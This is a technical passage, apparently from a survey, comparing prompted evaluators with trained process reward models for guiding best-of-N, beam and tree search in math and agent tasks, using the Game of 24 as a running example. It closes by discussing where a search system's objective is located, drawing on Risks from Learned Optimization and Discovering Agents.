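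For their final verifiers, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the prompted model agreed on the position of the error. In an earlier trial, this filter had kept about 40% of the data. The smaller of the two verifiers reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%, above the majority vote. The prompted model was instructed in writing to check whether each paragraph was logically and mathematically valid, so a written criterion shaped the labels, although the finished verifier does not need those instructions as input.

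Newer labeling rules move further from both human judgment and sampled answers. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checking to build chains of reasoning with controlled errors, so the position of the first error is known in advance. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) takes its labels from a teacher model that is a mixture of experts, a network that routes each token to a few of its many parts. Each step's label measures the teacher's confidence in this routing. A verifier trained on these labels predicts routing confidence, so it helps search only to the extent that routing confidence correlates with good reasoning.

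### Step scores in beam search and tree search

Zhang and colleagues tried the narrowest form of beam search, in which the proposer writes eight candidates for the next step and the search keeps only the one with the highest PRM score. With their largest PRM, this solved 66.6% of problems on average across seven benchmarks, while using an ORM to choose among eight complete solutions solved 66.5%. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that choosing after every step did slightly worse than choosing among whole solutions.

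Zhang and colleagues offer one explanation: a correct step may not lead to a solution. A correctness score rates only the reasoning so far, but a search heuristic has to estimate how likely that reasoning is to reach a correct answer. They suggest that value functions are better suited to search, which gives the Monte Carlo rule an advantage in this role despite its weakness at finding errors. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) had already used a learned value function where Tree of Thoughts uses a prompt, and trained it on solutions sampled from the proposer.

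Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, combined correctness and progress in one label. The value $v_k$ of a solution after $k$ steps starts at $v_0 = 0$ and changes with each step:

$$v_k = \max(v_{k-1} + w_k,\ 0),\qquad w_k = \frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1}\,(1-2r_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of steps still needed to reach the answer, and $r_k$ is 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one, the reverse of the usual convention. If a solution takes four correct steps, the values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the second step is wrong, three steps are still needed, so $w_2 = -0.75/4 \approx -0.19$ and the value falls from 0.25 to about 0.06.

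For math problems, the labels come from search trees. The proposer generates a tree of partial solutions, a program checks the final answers, and a step counts as correct if at least one branch below it reaches the correct answer. This applies Math-Shepherd's hard rule to a tree. The verifier then learns to predict $v_k$ from the question and the steps so far.

At test time, the verifier guides a form of Monte Carlo tree search:

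1. The search selects a path to the end of the tree in the usual way, by value plus a bonus for rarely visited branches.
2. If the value there is at least 0.9, the search stops and returns that solution.
3. Otherwise, a prompt has the proposer review the partial solution, and the proposer can end the reasoning at this point.
4. If it continues, the proposer writes several next steps and the verifier scores each one.
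5. The search looks a few steps beyond the best of them and blends the highest value it finds into that step's score. With equal weights, a step scored 0.5 that leads to a 0.8 ends up at 0.65.
6. Each earlier point on the path takes the average value of its branches, weighted by how often the search has visited them.

The verifier's score is both the heuristic and, with a threshold of 0.9, the goal test, so a wrong solution that scores 0.92 ends the search. The third step also uses a prompted judgment, so even this system does not rely only on its trained verifier.

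Both the proposer and the verifier then train on the results of these searches, and the cycle repeats. After several rounds, the system reached 48.5% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for a majority vote. The labels change between rounds even though the labeling rule stays the same, because a better proposer can reach the right answer from steps where it used to fail.

### Verifiers that write, and verifiers without step labels

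The verifiers described so far are *discriminative*, meaning they read a solution and return scores. A *generative* verifier first writes out a check of the reasoning and then gives its verdict. The subtitle of *Generative Verifiers* (2024) calls this "reward modeling as next-token prediction". The model generates its judgment like any other text, and the probability of the verdict can serve as the score. According to *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), one benefit is that the model can give reasons for its judgments. *VeriGate* (2026) classifies ThinkPRM, a 2025 verifier that reasons at length before it scores, as a generative PRM.

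Like the prompted evaluators in Tree of Thoughts, a generative verifier can follow an instruction and write an analysis, but it has been further trained for a particular kind of judgment. Its written analysis may show a reader why a step scored badly, which a numerical score alone cannot do.

An *implicit* PRM gets step scores without step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) starts with two language models, a trained one $\pi_\theta$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score of a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to it. Training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ so that this score matches the final-answer labels. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, the score splits into one term per step:

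$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the steps before it. If the trained model gives the first step a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, that step scores $\log 2 = 0.69$. If they give the second step 0.1 and 0.3, it scores −1.10, and the whole solution scores −0.41.

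The evidence for implicit PRMs is mixed. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, they beat the other verifiers tested on MATH, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve them further. But when Zhang and colleagues tested two implicit PRMs from the EurusPRM series, they scored an F1 of about 31 on ProcessBench. Their best-of-8 accuracy was about 62%, lower than that of majority voting. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit" more broadly, for any PRM that learns from outcomes, self-evaluation or consistency instead of annotated steps.

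### A verifier for the Game of 24

The Game of 24 illustrates what a verifier would learn from each labelling rule. With 4, 4 and 10 left, the step 10 − 4 = 6 can still lead to 24, 4 × 4 = 16 can lead to 26 but not 24, and 4 + 4 = 8 can lead to neither.

A verifier trained only on whether the arithmetic is correct would give all three steps the same score. It would not need retraining for a target of 26, but it could not help choose between these steps for either target. PRM800K's rule is close to this arithmetic-only standard if neutral counts as positive, because a labeler could reasonably call 4 + 4 = 8 correct but unhelpful. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, that step would be a major mistake, because the player has to undo it to win. Its Monte Carlo label would be 0, because no continuation can succeed.

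The rules that produce a useful heuristic thus depend on the target. With Monte Carlo labels, the number 24 appears in the goal test that checks each finished continuation. That test determines the labels used to train the verifier, but the trained verifier never runs it, so changing the 24 in the test after training would not change any score.

Whether the verifier has any input for a new target depends on the wording of the question. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes a PRM as a function of the question $q$, the earlier steps and the current step:

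$$p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t)$$

A verifier trained on varied math problems has to use the question to predict the labels well, because the question changes from one example to the next. A new question then gives it a new problem to judge without any change to its weights. In the Game of 24, the question may be only four numbers, so the input has no place to specify a different target, such as 26. Even if the question includes "make 24", those words are the same in every training example, so they don't help predict the labels. Training on the game therefore wouldn't teach the verifier to respond to "make 26", though it might still do so sensibly because of what the underlying language model learned earlier. To support a different target, a designer could change the goal test, relabel the steps and retrain the verifier, or could vary the target in training from the start, as Countdown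 does.

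## Which kind of scorer steers search more accurately?

Training a model to judge reasoning usually works better than prompting the same model to do it. But designers can prompt the strongest general model available, while most published verifiers are trained from smaller open models, and the stronger prompted model now tends to judge more accurately than these verifiers. These results concern correctness, which designers built both kinds of evaluator to judge, and they don't show how well either would serve a different goal.

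### One model, prompted and trained

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, made the most direct comparison. They took open reasoning models, which write at length before answering, and turned each into an evaluator in different ways:

- The *judge* gets only a prompt, which has it criticize every step and then answer yes or no to whether the solution is correct.
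- *ThinkPRM* is the same model after brief training on 1,000 written checks of solutions, containing about 8,000 step labels.
- *DiscPRM* is the same model trained as a discriminative classifier on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels.

To produce the 1,000 checks, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, review solutions from PRM800K. They kept a check only if it had the right format, was fairly short and agreed with the human label on every step. Training a 14B model on these checks took an hour and a half on one processor. (The B counts a model's weights in billions.)

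The table gives F1 scores on olympiad problems from ProcessBench, where random guessing scores 39.1. The R1-Qwen models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

| Base model | Judge: F1 | Judge: unusable outputs | ThinkPRM: F1 | ThinkPRM: unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
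| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

ThinkPRM also beat DiscPRM by up to 8 F1 points, although DiscPRM was trained on about 90 times as many labels. The advantage was less clear in search. In beam search on 100 problems from MATH, the 1.5B ThinkPRM beat the judge and led DiscPRM by about 5 points, or only about five problems. In best-of-N on the same problems, the 14B ThinkPRM sometimes only matched DiscPRM.

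### Why the judge failed

Many of the judge's outputs contained no verdict that a program could extract. Sometimes the judge tried to solve the problem itself instead of checking the solution, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to its earlier training. At other times it kept trying new ways of checking until it ran out of space, or got stuck repeating itself. The 14B judge's accurate checks mostly took under 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000.

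Unusable outputs can't be the whole explanation, since on the olympiad problems QwQ produced more of them after training and still gained over 22 points. Changing a few words of the prompt could also move the F1 score by 3 or 4 points, and a different format could move it much further. Khalifa and colleagues tried a prompt that has the model find the first wrong step before answering yes or no. On Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad problems, this cut ThinkPRM's lead from 18 points to 9 for the 14B model and from 18 to 4 for QwQ. A third prompt, which required a verdict on every step, lowered QwQ's score by 19 points on the same problems but slightly raised the 14B model's.

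The table somewhat overstates the advantage of training because it doesn't use the best available prompt. Even with that prompt, 17 to 18% of the outputs were unusable, and some of the remaining gap may come from judges that never finished.

ThinkPRM's training data consisted entirely of short checks that end in a proper verdict, so the training taught the models to finish their checks as well as to judge. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* supports the idea that language models already have much of the necessary ability. Its verifier, trained without step labels, beat a prompted judge on ProcessBench by 8 to 14 points of F1, and the paper attributes this to distilling the language model's own ability to evaluate. In the ThinkPRM experiment, though, the smaller models learned from checks written by the larger QwQ, so they may also have acquired some of QwQ's skill.

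This training covered only math, yet ThinkPRM led DiscPRM by 8 points when choosing among answers to graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on programming problems. Training on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 improved its results in math but made it somewhat less accurate in other fields.

### Choosing among an agent's attempts

A prompted judge did worse still in *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which tested evaluators on nine agent tasks, including online shopping, simulated household chores, text games and the use of software tools. The proposer and all the evaluators were versions of the same 8B Llama model. The proposer made five attempts at each task and the evaluator picked one. The baseline was a single *greedy* attempt, in which the proposer always wrote its most likely next token.

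| Evaluator | Average of nine tasks | Simulated science experiments | Tool queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one greedy attempt) | 52.7 | 48.5 | 76.1 |
| Verifier trained on step values | 61.5 | 50.1 | 82.1 |
| Implicit verifier | 54.7 | 35.4 | 81.2 |
| Prompted judge | 52.1 | 29.3 | 83.1 |

The best verifier learned its step values from search trees built on three of the nine tasks, so the other six were new to it. The judge was slightly better on tool queries, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the smaller search space of those tasks, but on average its choices were no better than those made without an evaluator.

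The greedy attempt is a harsh baseline, however. Two of the three evaluators scored far below it on the science experiments, which suggests that the five sampled attempts were often worse than the greedy one. A random pick from the five would be a fairer test of whether the judge helped, but Xia and colleagues don't report one.

They conclude that an 8B model can't guide search effectively without reward training. That is reasonable for a small model from 2024, but it doesn't extend to much stronger models, since Kwok and colleagues' prompted evaluator beat specialized reward models in robotics. The trained verifier also did badly on one task. It had learned from a Llama model's attempts, and when it chose among a Qwen model's attempts instead, the score on tool queries dropped from 80.0 to 48.3, although the average over all nine tasks still rose.

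### ProcessBench from 2024 to 2026

ProcessBench has tracked this contest for longest. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level, and experts marked the first error in each. If an evaluator is right on a fraction $a$ of the flawed solutions and a fraction $b$ of the sound ones, its F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

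This formula gives one-sided evaluators low scores. An evaluator that approves 95% of sound solutions but finds the error in only 5% of flawed ones scores 9.5 out of 100. Khalifa and colleagues appear to have scored only the yes-or-no verdict, not the position of the error, so their figures are not comparable with these.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the same 7B Qwen math model scored 19.9 with a prompt and 56.5 after training on PRM800K. But OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 with only a prompt, while the best PRM from outside Zheng's group reached 42.1.

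Several of the PRMs were weak partly because they were trained on Monte Carlo labels, which tend to miss wrong steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues found that such solutions become more common as problems get harder. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Better labels have since closed most of the gap in math. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 PRMs and 11 prompted models on ProcessBench and on a new benchmark of science and logic problems. The prompted models included here reasoned at length before answering.

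| Evaluator | Kind | Math (ProcessBench) | Science and logic (LSR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | trained | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | trained | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | trained beyond math | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted | 75.7 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | prompted | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | prompted | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | prompted | 84.4 | 64.4 |

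The best prompted model leads the best PRM by 6 points in math and by 27 in science and logic. The models differ in size and age, and the two Qwen PRMs are from early 2025, so this compares the off-the-shelf options available to a designer more than it compares prompting with training. The 7B PRM and Qwen3-8B are the closest in size, and they are nearly level in math and 13 points apart in science and logic.

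Much of the prompted models' strength comes from reasoning before they answer. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B fell to 59.3 in math and GPT-5.5 to 72.7, both below the two Qwen PRMs. A classifier can't reason before it scores. ThinkPRM is trained but also writes out its reasoning, which may be why it did so well with so few labels.

Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight outputs and reported 58.0 for Llama-3.3-70B, while Sun and colleagues averaged single runs and reported 52.6. *GPRM* (2026), a paper on a newer trained verifier, still lists o1-mini's 87.9 among its comparisons, but that figure doesn't show that o1-mini is a better critic than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

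The two kinds of evaluator also tend to make different mistakes. On flawed solutions in science and logic, the four best PRMs missed the first wrong step 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.6% for the four best prompted models. The prompted models more often flagged an earlier, correct step, doing so in 28.6% of cases compared with 22.7% for the PRMs.

How much either mistake harms a search depends on which candidates it affects. An evaluator that is equally severe on every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged, but a false alarm about one good step can make beam search discard it permanently. Finding errors also does not guarantee picking right answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats these as different properties that need separate tests, and Zhang and colleagues' three sets of labels had already ranked in opposite orders on the two properties.

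### How accurate must an evaluator be for tree search?

Chen and colleagues studied this question in 2024 by simulating evaluators of different quality. Each evaluator looked up a program's true score $s$, then reported $s$ with a set probability and $1-s$ otherwise. The tasks were solving math word problems and writing database queries, and the search methods included tree search and *re-ranking*, which is best-of-N with five candidates.

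Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator became more reliable. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator's probability of being correct was 0.8 or less, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to outperform it. With a perfect evaluator on one set of database queries, tree search got 76.2% right and re-ranking 71.0%. Tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower.

Tree search needs a better evaluator than re-ranking does because it uses scores before the programs are finished. When a wrong partial program gets a high score, the search commits to it and hardly explores the alternatives, whereas re-ranking finishes all five candidates before choosing among them. In a search that can't go back, the chance of an error also grows with each choice. If the search makes five choices in a row and gets each one right 90% of the time, it stays on a good path 59% of the time. At 80%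 accuracy per choice, this falls to 33%.

Real evaluators mostly fell short. The table shows how often each evaluator scored a correct database query above a wrong one. In the last column, the evaluator could also see whether the query ran and what it returned.

| Evaluator | Query text only | With results of running it |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, prompted | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained | 69.7% | 88.5% |
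| GPT-3.5, prompted | 67.0% | 90.0% |

Training added 11.5 points to CodeLlama, but providing the results of running the query added 25.4 points without training. When a candidate can be run, giving the evaluator the results may matter more than the choice between prompting and training.

Even so, tree search with the best of these evaluators didn't beat re-ranking. The trained CodeLlama got 67.5% with tree search and 70.3% with re-ranking, and GPT-3.5 got 66.0% and 67.0%. An evaluator accuracy of 90% therefore doesn't guarantee that tree search will beat re-ranking. GPT-4 reached 93.8% on the math problems from a prompt alone, but Chen and colleagues judged it too expensive for the search experiments, so they never tested their pessimism about 2024 models on the strongest one.

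A year later, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a stronger verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with a 7B Qwen proposer on 23 sets of math problems, and the result did not change.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 candidates | 71.9% |
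| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| Perfect choice among 8 solutions | 79.8% |

Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree, so it depends heavily on the scores. It reached fewer finished solutions than the other methods. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were statistically indistinguishable from best-of-8 but generated far more text. Best-of-8 gained only 1.3 points over a majority vote, out of a possible 8.4.

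Looking at more candidates didn't help either. When the search kept only the best next step, raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 left accuracy at about 71%. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a rule that keeps sampling steps until the expected improvement from one more is too small to justify sampling it, and this reached 71.4%.

They blame the unreliable scores of unfinished solutions. The PRM's score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also weaker on problems unlike those in GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM was trained on.

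Some of the decline toward the start is unavoidable. A sound beginning can still be followed by a mistake, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would predict the outcome less well early on. This explains less well why the PRM's predictions are still weak near the end. The study shows the limits of this PRM in tree search, but it covers only one proposer and no prompted evaluator, so it doesn't show that a prompt would do better. Kwok and colleagues' gains from choosing among an agent's actions at each step suggest that a strong prompted evaluator can help before the work is finished, though they didn't compare it with a trained one in that setting.

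### Two systems on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Proofs are harder to evaluate because they often have no final answer to compare with a key. Two systems that relied on different kinds of evaluator each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used only prompts. A general model writes a proof and tries to improve it. Given a second prompt, the model then grades the proof and lists its errors and gaps. It corrects and regrades the proof until the proof passes several reviews in a row. The procedure solved five problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Selecting the best of 32 attempts by the same models had earned 21% to 38% of the marks.

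*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained its verifier on proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. A further check rewarded the verifier for reporting only real flaws. The verifier's scores were then the reward for training the proposer, and at test time they determined which proofs the system kept and refined.

The tie is weak evidence about whether prompted or trained scorers steer search more accurately. The systems used different base models and different amounts of computation, and DeepSeek trained its proposer as well as its verifier, so nobody can tell how much of its result came from better scoring. The models that Huang and Yang prompted had also already been trained extensively in mathematics. With only six problems, one more solution would have put one system 17 percentage points ahead. Isolating the evaluator would require giving both kinds of scorer the same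 candidate proofs and computing budget, and having experts grade the proofs each selects.

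## In which part of each system does the objective lie?

A prompted evaluator's score depends on the candidate, the model's weights and the criterion in the prompt. A trained verifier's score depends only on the candidate and the weights. If $x$ is a candidate together with the problem it answers, the two scores are

$$f(x;\ \text{weights},\ \text{criterion})\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x;\ \text{weights})$$

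*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) defines a prompted judge in much the same way, and counts one model with two rubrics as two different evaluators. Changing the model also changes the evaluator, even if the rubric stays the same. In the paper, three large models scored answers by the same rubrics. Even the rubrics that produced the most agreement reached only 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

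The lack of a criterion argument in $g$ may matter less than it seems, because once someone fixes the criterion, $f$ is also a function of only $x$ and the weights. *Prompt Baking* (2024) introduces a way to make this permanent by converting a model's weights and a prompt into new weights that are meant to behave, without the prompt, as the old ones did with it. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) builds on the related finding that a prompt's influence is mathematically equivalent to an implicit change in the weights.

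The objective could lie in the criterion, in the evaluator's weights or in the labels used to train those weights. The proposer, the search rule and the goal test also affect which solution the system returns. Choosing among these candidates requires a standard for deciding where an objective lies, and the standards in use give different answers.

### Explicit representation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, regardless of its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer because it runs no search, although the person who designed it was an optimizer.

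Hubinger and colleagues were worried about searches that arise unplanned inside a neural network. Here engineers wrote the search in ordinary code, so the definition is easy to apply. The objective function is whatever the search rule maximizes, which is $f$ in one design and $g$ in the other. The labels are excluded because they belong to the objective that shaped the system in training, which Hubinger and colleagues separate from the one the system goes on to use. After training, the outputs no longer depend on the training objective. The proposer is also excluded, because it supplies candidates but no scores. In Tree of Thoughts, the constants in the code that turn ratings into numbers are included, because they are part of the function that the search maximizes.

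The definition leaves open whether the objective lies in the criterion or in the weights inside $f$. The essay *Searching for Search* compares two hand-written algorithms. In A*, a standard route-finding method, the target is a coordinate that a distance formula takes as input. In Monte Carlo tree search, the target is the evaluation function. A prompted evaluator looks like A*, with the criterion as the coordinate and the weights as the formula. A trained verifier looks like the evaluation function in Monte Carlo tree search, since it has no separate coordinate.

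An objective can be represented without anyone being able to read it, but its presence is then hard to confirm. Someone could look for the number 24 in a verifier's weights with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a feature off a network's internal activity, but the probe could be detecting something that merely accompanies 24. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a probe for "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero, which might actually be detecting how many pieces are on the board.

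### Intervention

A more experimental test is to replace one part, hold the rest fixed and see whether the search's goal changes. This adapts an idea from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set other prices if its customers became more sensitive to them. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

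| Part replaced | Effect with a prompted evaluator | Effect with a trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Scores can change at once | Usually no such input |
| Evaluator's weights | Same words, applied differently | New scoring function |
| Labels | None collected for the task | None until someone retrains |
| Proposer | Different candidates | Different candidates |
| Search rule | Scores count for more or less | Scores count for more or less |
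| Goal test | Different finished candidates pass | Different finished candidates pass |

The output changes in almost every row, so a changed output can't be the whole test. Kenton and colleagues raise this problem for an earlier definition of optimizing systems, since changing nearly anything in a causal model changes the outcome. The test has to distinguish redirecting a search from damaging it. When Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator in the Game of 24, the success rate fell by ten percentage points, but the search was still for ways to make 24. A reasonable rule is that a part holds the objective if replacing it makes the search pursue a different goal about as competently as it pursued the old one.

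By this rule, the prompted design's objective lies in the criterion, provided that the model follows new wording, which needs to be tested. The trained design's objective lies in the weights. The labels are harder to classify, because changing the target in a Monte Carlo labeling test redirects the verifier only if the change comes before training.

Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between interventions before and after a system settles on its policy. If someone converts a heater into a cooler, its thermostat will not adapt, but the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. In this sense, a trained verifier responds to a new goal only when we count its labels and training procedure as part of the system.

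No experiment of this kind can measure how much of the objective of $f$ lies in the criterion and how much lies in the weights. A criterion has no effect on a model that can't interpret it, and weights that can apply many criteria give no particular score until someone supplies a criterion.

### Prediction

People usually attribute an objective to a system to predict what it will do in untried cases. By this standard, the objective lies in whichever part or description of the system predicts its behavior well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a formal version, in which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it optimizes for that goal.

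For a prompted evaluator, an obvious place to look for the objective is the criterion in the prompt. If the prompt gives 26 as the target, a reader can predict that, with 4, 4 and 10 left, the search will rank 4 × 4 = 16 above 10 − 4 = 6. For a trained verifier, the labeling rule predicts scores fairly well on problems like those in training but less well elsewhere, because many scoring functions fit the same labels. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to either, and we can't tell which from its behavior in training.

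Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the problem is more fundamental than missing data. In one of their examples, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese. All of its routes are equally good for getting cheese, so its behavior can't show whether it wants any. Similarly, in the Game of 24, eight of the ten possible results from 4, 4 and 10 lead to neither 24 nor 26, so a search's choice among those eight gives no evidence about its target. They also point out that a goal can always be specified more finely. For example, "make 24" and "make 24 in three operations" predict the same moves, because every solution with four numbers takes exactly three operations.

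They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one measures only how well a chosen model fits a system. That seems too strong for a search whose scoring function anyone can call, but the concern does apply to describing that function in words. The description "returns whatever scores highest" is true of any best-of-N system, but it can't be used to predict the result on a new problem without running the evaluator. "Looks for valid proofs" would allow much more prediction, but it may be false. Because behavioral evidence is limited, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also probes the agent's internal activity for multi-step plans and beliefs about its surroundings, though those probes need interpreting too.

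The three standards can diverge when a prompt is baked into the weights. Suppose baking works perfectly, so that the new weights give every candidate the score that the old weights gave with the prompt. The old criterion still predicts the search's choices, so the objective is the same by the predictive standard. It has moved by the other two, because the criterion is no longer represented as text and an engineer who wants a new goal has no prompt to edit.

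### The proposer's share

The explicit-representation standard leaves out the proposer, which makes predictions worse. Suppose the target has changed to 26, and the evaluator correctly gives 4 × 4 = 16 a score of 1 and 10 − 4 = 6 a score of 0. But the proposer has seen many games with the target 24, and of these two steps it writes 10 − 4 = 6 with probability 0.9 and 4 × 4 = 16 with probability 0.1.

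One way to combine the two is the *tilted distribution*, which multiplies each candidate's proposal probability $p(x)$ by a factor that grows with its score $r(x)$:

$$q(x)\ \propto\ p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much the proposer's habits count. When $\beta$ is very large, $q$ is almost the same as $p$, and when it is close to zero, the highest scorer nearly always wins. (Some papers write $\beta$ for the inverse of this constant.) The formula is the exact solution to a common problem in training language models, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain. The aim is to maximize the average score minus $\beta$ times the *KL divergence* from the original model, where

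$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$. A search can approximate the same distribution without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this by drawing 8,192 responses to each prompt and reweighting them by their scores.

In the example, 4 × 4 = 16 has a weight of $0.1\,e^{1/\beta}$ and the other step has a weight of 0.9. With $\beta=1$ the weights are 0.27 and 0.9, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 a 23% chance of being picked, so the system usually picks the step that its evaluator scored 0. The last column of the table shows the result when the proposer writes the better step only 1% of the time.

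| How the system selects | Chance of 4 × 4 = 16 if proposed 10% of the time | If proposed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted, $\beta=1$ | 23% | 3% |
| Tilted, $\beta=0.25$ | 86% | 36% |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 4% |
| Best-of-16 | 81% | 15% |

The evaluator is the same and perfect throughout, yet the choices range from 3% to 86%. The tilted distribution is what a uniform proposer would produce if the score were $r(x)+\beta\log p(x)$. With $\beta=0.25$, a candidate that is ten times less likely to be proposed loses 0.58 points. Someone who saw only the 86% could not tell this system from one with a uniform proposer and an evaluator that scores 4 × 4 = 16 only 0.45 higher.

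Best-of-N does not follow the tilted formula in general. Its choices depend only on how the candidates rank, so multiplying every score by ten changes nothing. In the tilted distribution, the same change is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by ten. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), best-of-N multiplies a candidate's probability by $N F^{N-1}$ when ties are negligible, where $F$ is the share of the proposer's output that scores no higher than the candidate. This equals the tilted factor only if the score is a multiple of $\log F$ plus a constant. Because $F$ is at most 1, best-of-N can multiply a candidate's probability by at most $N$. A solution that the proposer writes once in a million attempts therefore has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of being chosen with best-of-16, however good it is.

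The divergence from the proposer has a limit too:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{best-of-}N\,\|\,p)\ \le\ \log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=16$ the bound is 1.84, and the actual divergence in the 10% example is 1.42. Earlier papers treated the bound as an exact value. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with an example of two equally likely answers, where the divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.69$ but the bound grows without limit as $N$ increases. The bound is nearly exact when every candidate is so improbable that samples rarely repeat, which is more plausible for whole proofs than for single steps of arithmetic.

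*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats $p(x)$ as a prior and the score as evidence, which makes the proposer's contribution look more like a belief than part of an objective. Most of what a proposer does is also neutral between goals. By the measure in *Searching for Search*, finding one solution among $2^n$ candidates takes $n$ bits of optimization, so choosing one of 16 samples supplies at most 4 bits. Narrowing all possible strings down to legal arithmetic, as the proposer does, takes far more bits, but legal arithmetic is as useful for reaching 26 as for reaching 24.

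The lean toward 10 − 4 = 6 is different because it favors one target over the other. It is part of the effective objective, meaning what the system's choices favor, even if nobody would call it a goal of the proposer. Because of this lean, a search can stay partly aimed at its old target even after the evaluator has been perfectly retargeted.

### Is the prompt only a pointer?

The instruction "Evaluate if given numbers can reach 24" contains no arithmetic. The model's weights hold the knowledge of what it means to reach a number and how to notice that a combination works. This suggests that the prompt only refers to the objective, and that the objective itself, including any mistakes in it, is in the weights. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training required, so the model's concept may be less precise than the prompt's wording suggests. GPT-4 failed in this way when it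 rejected the crossword answer "agend".

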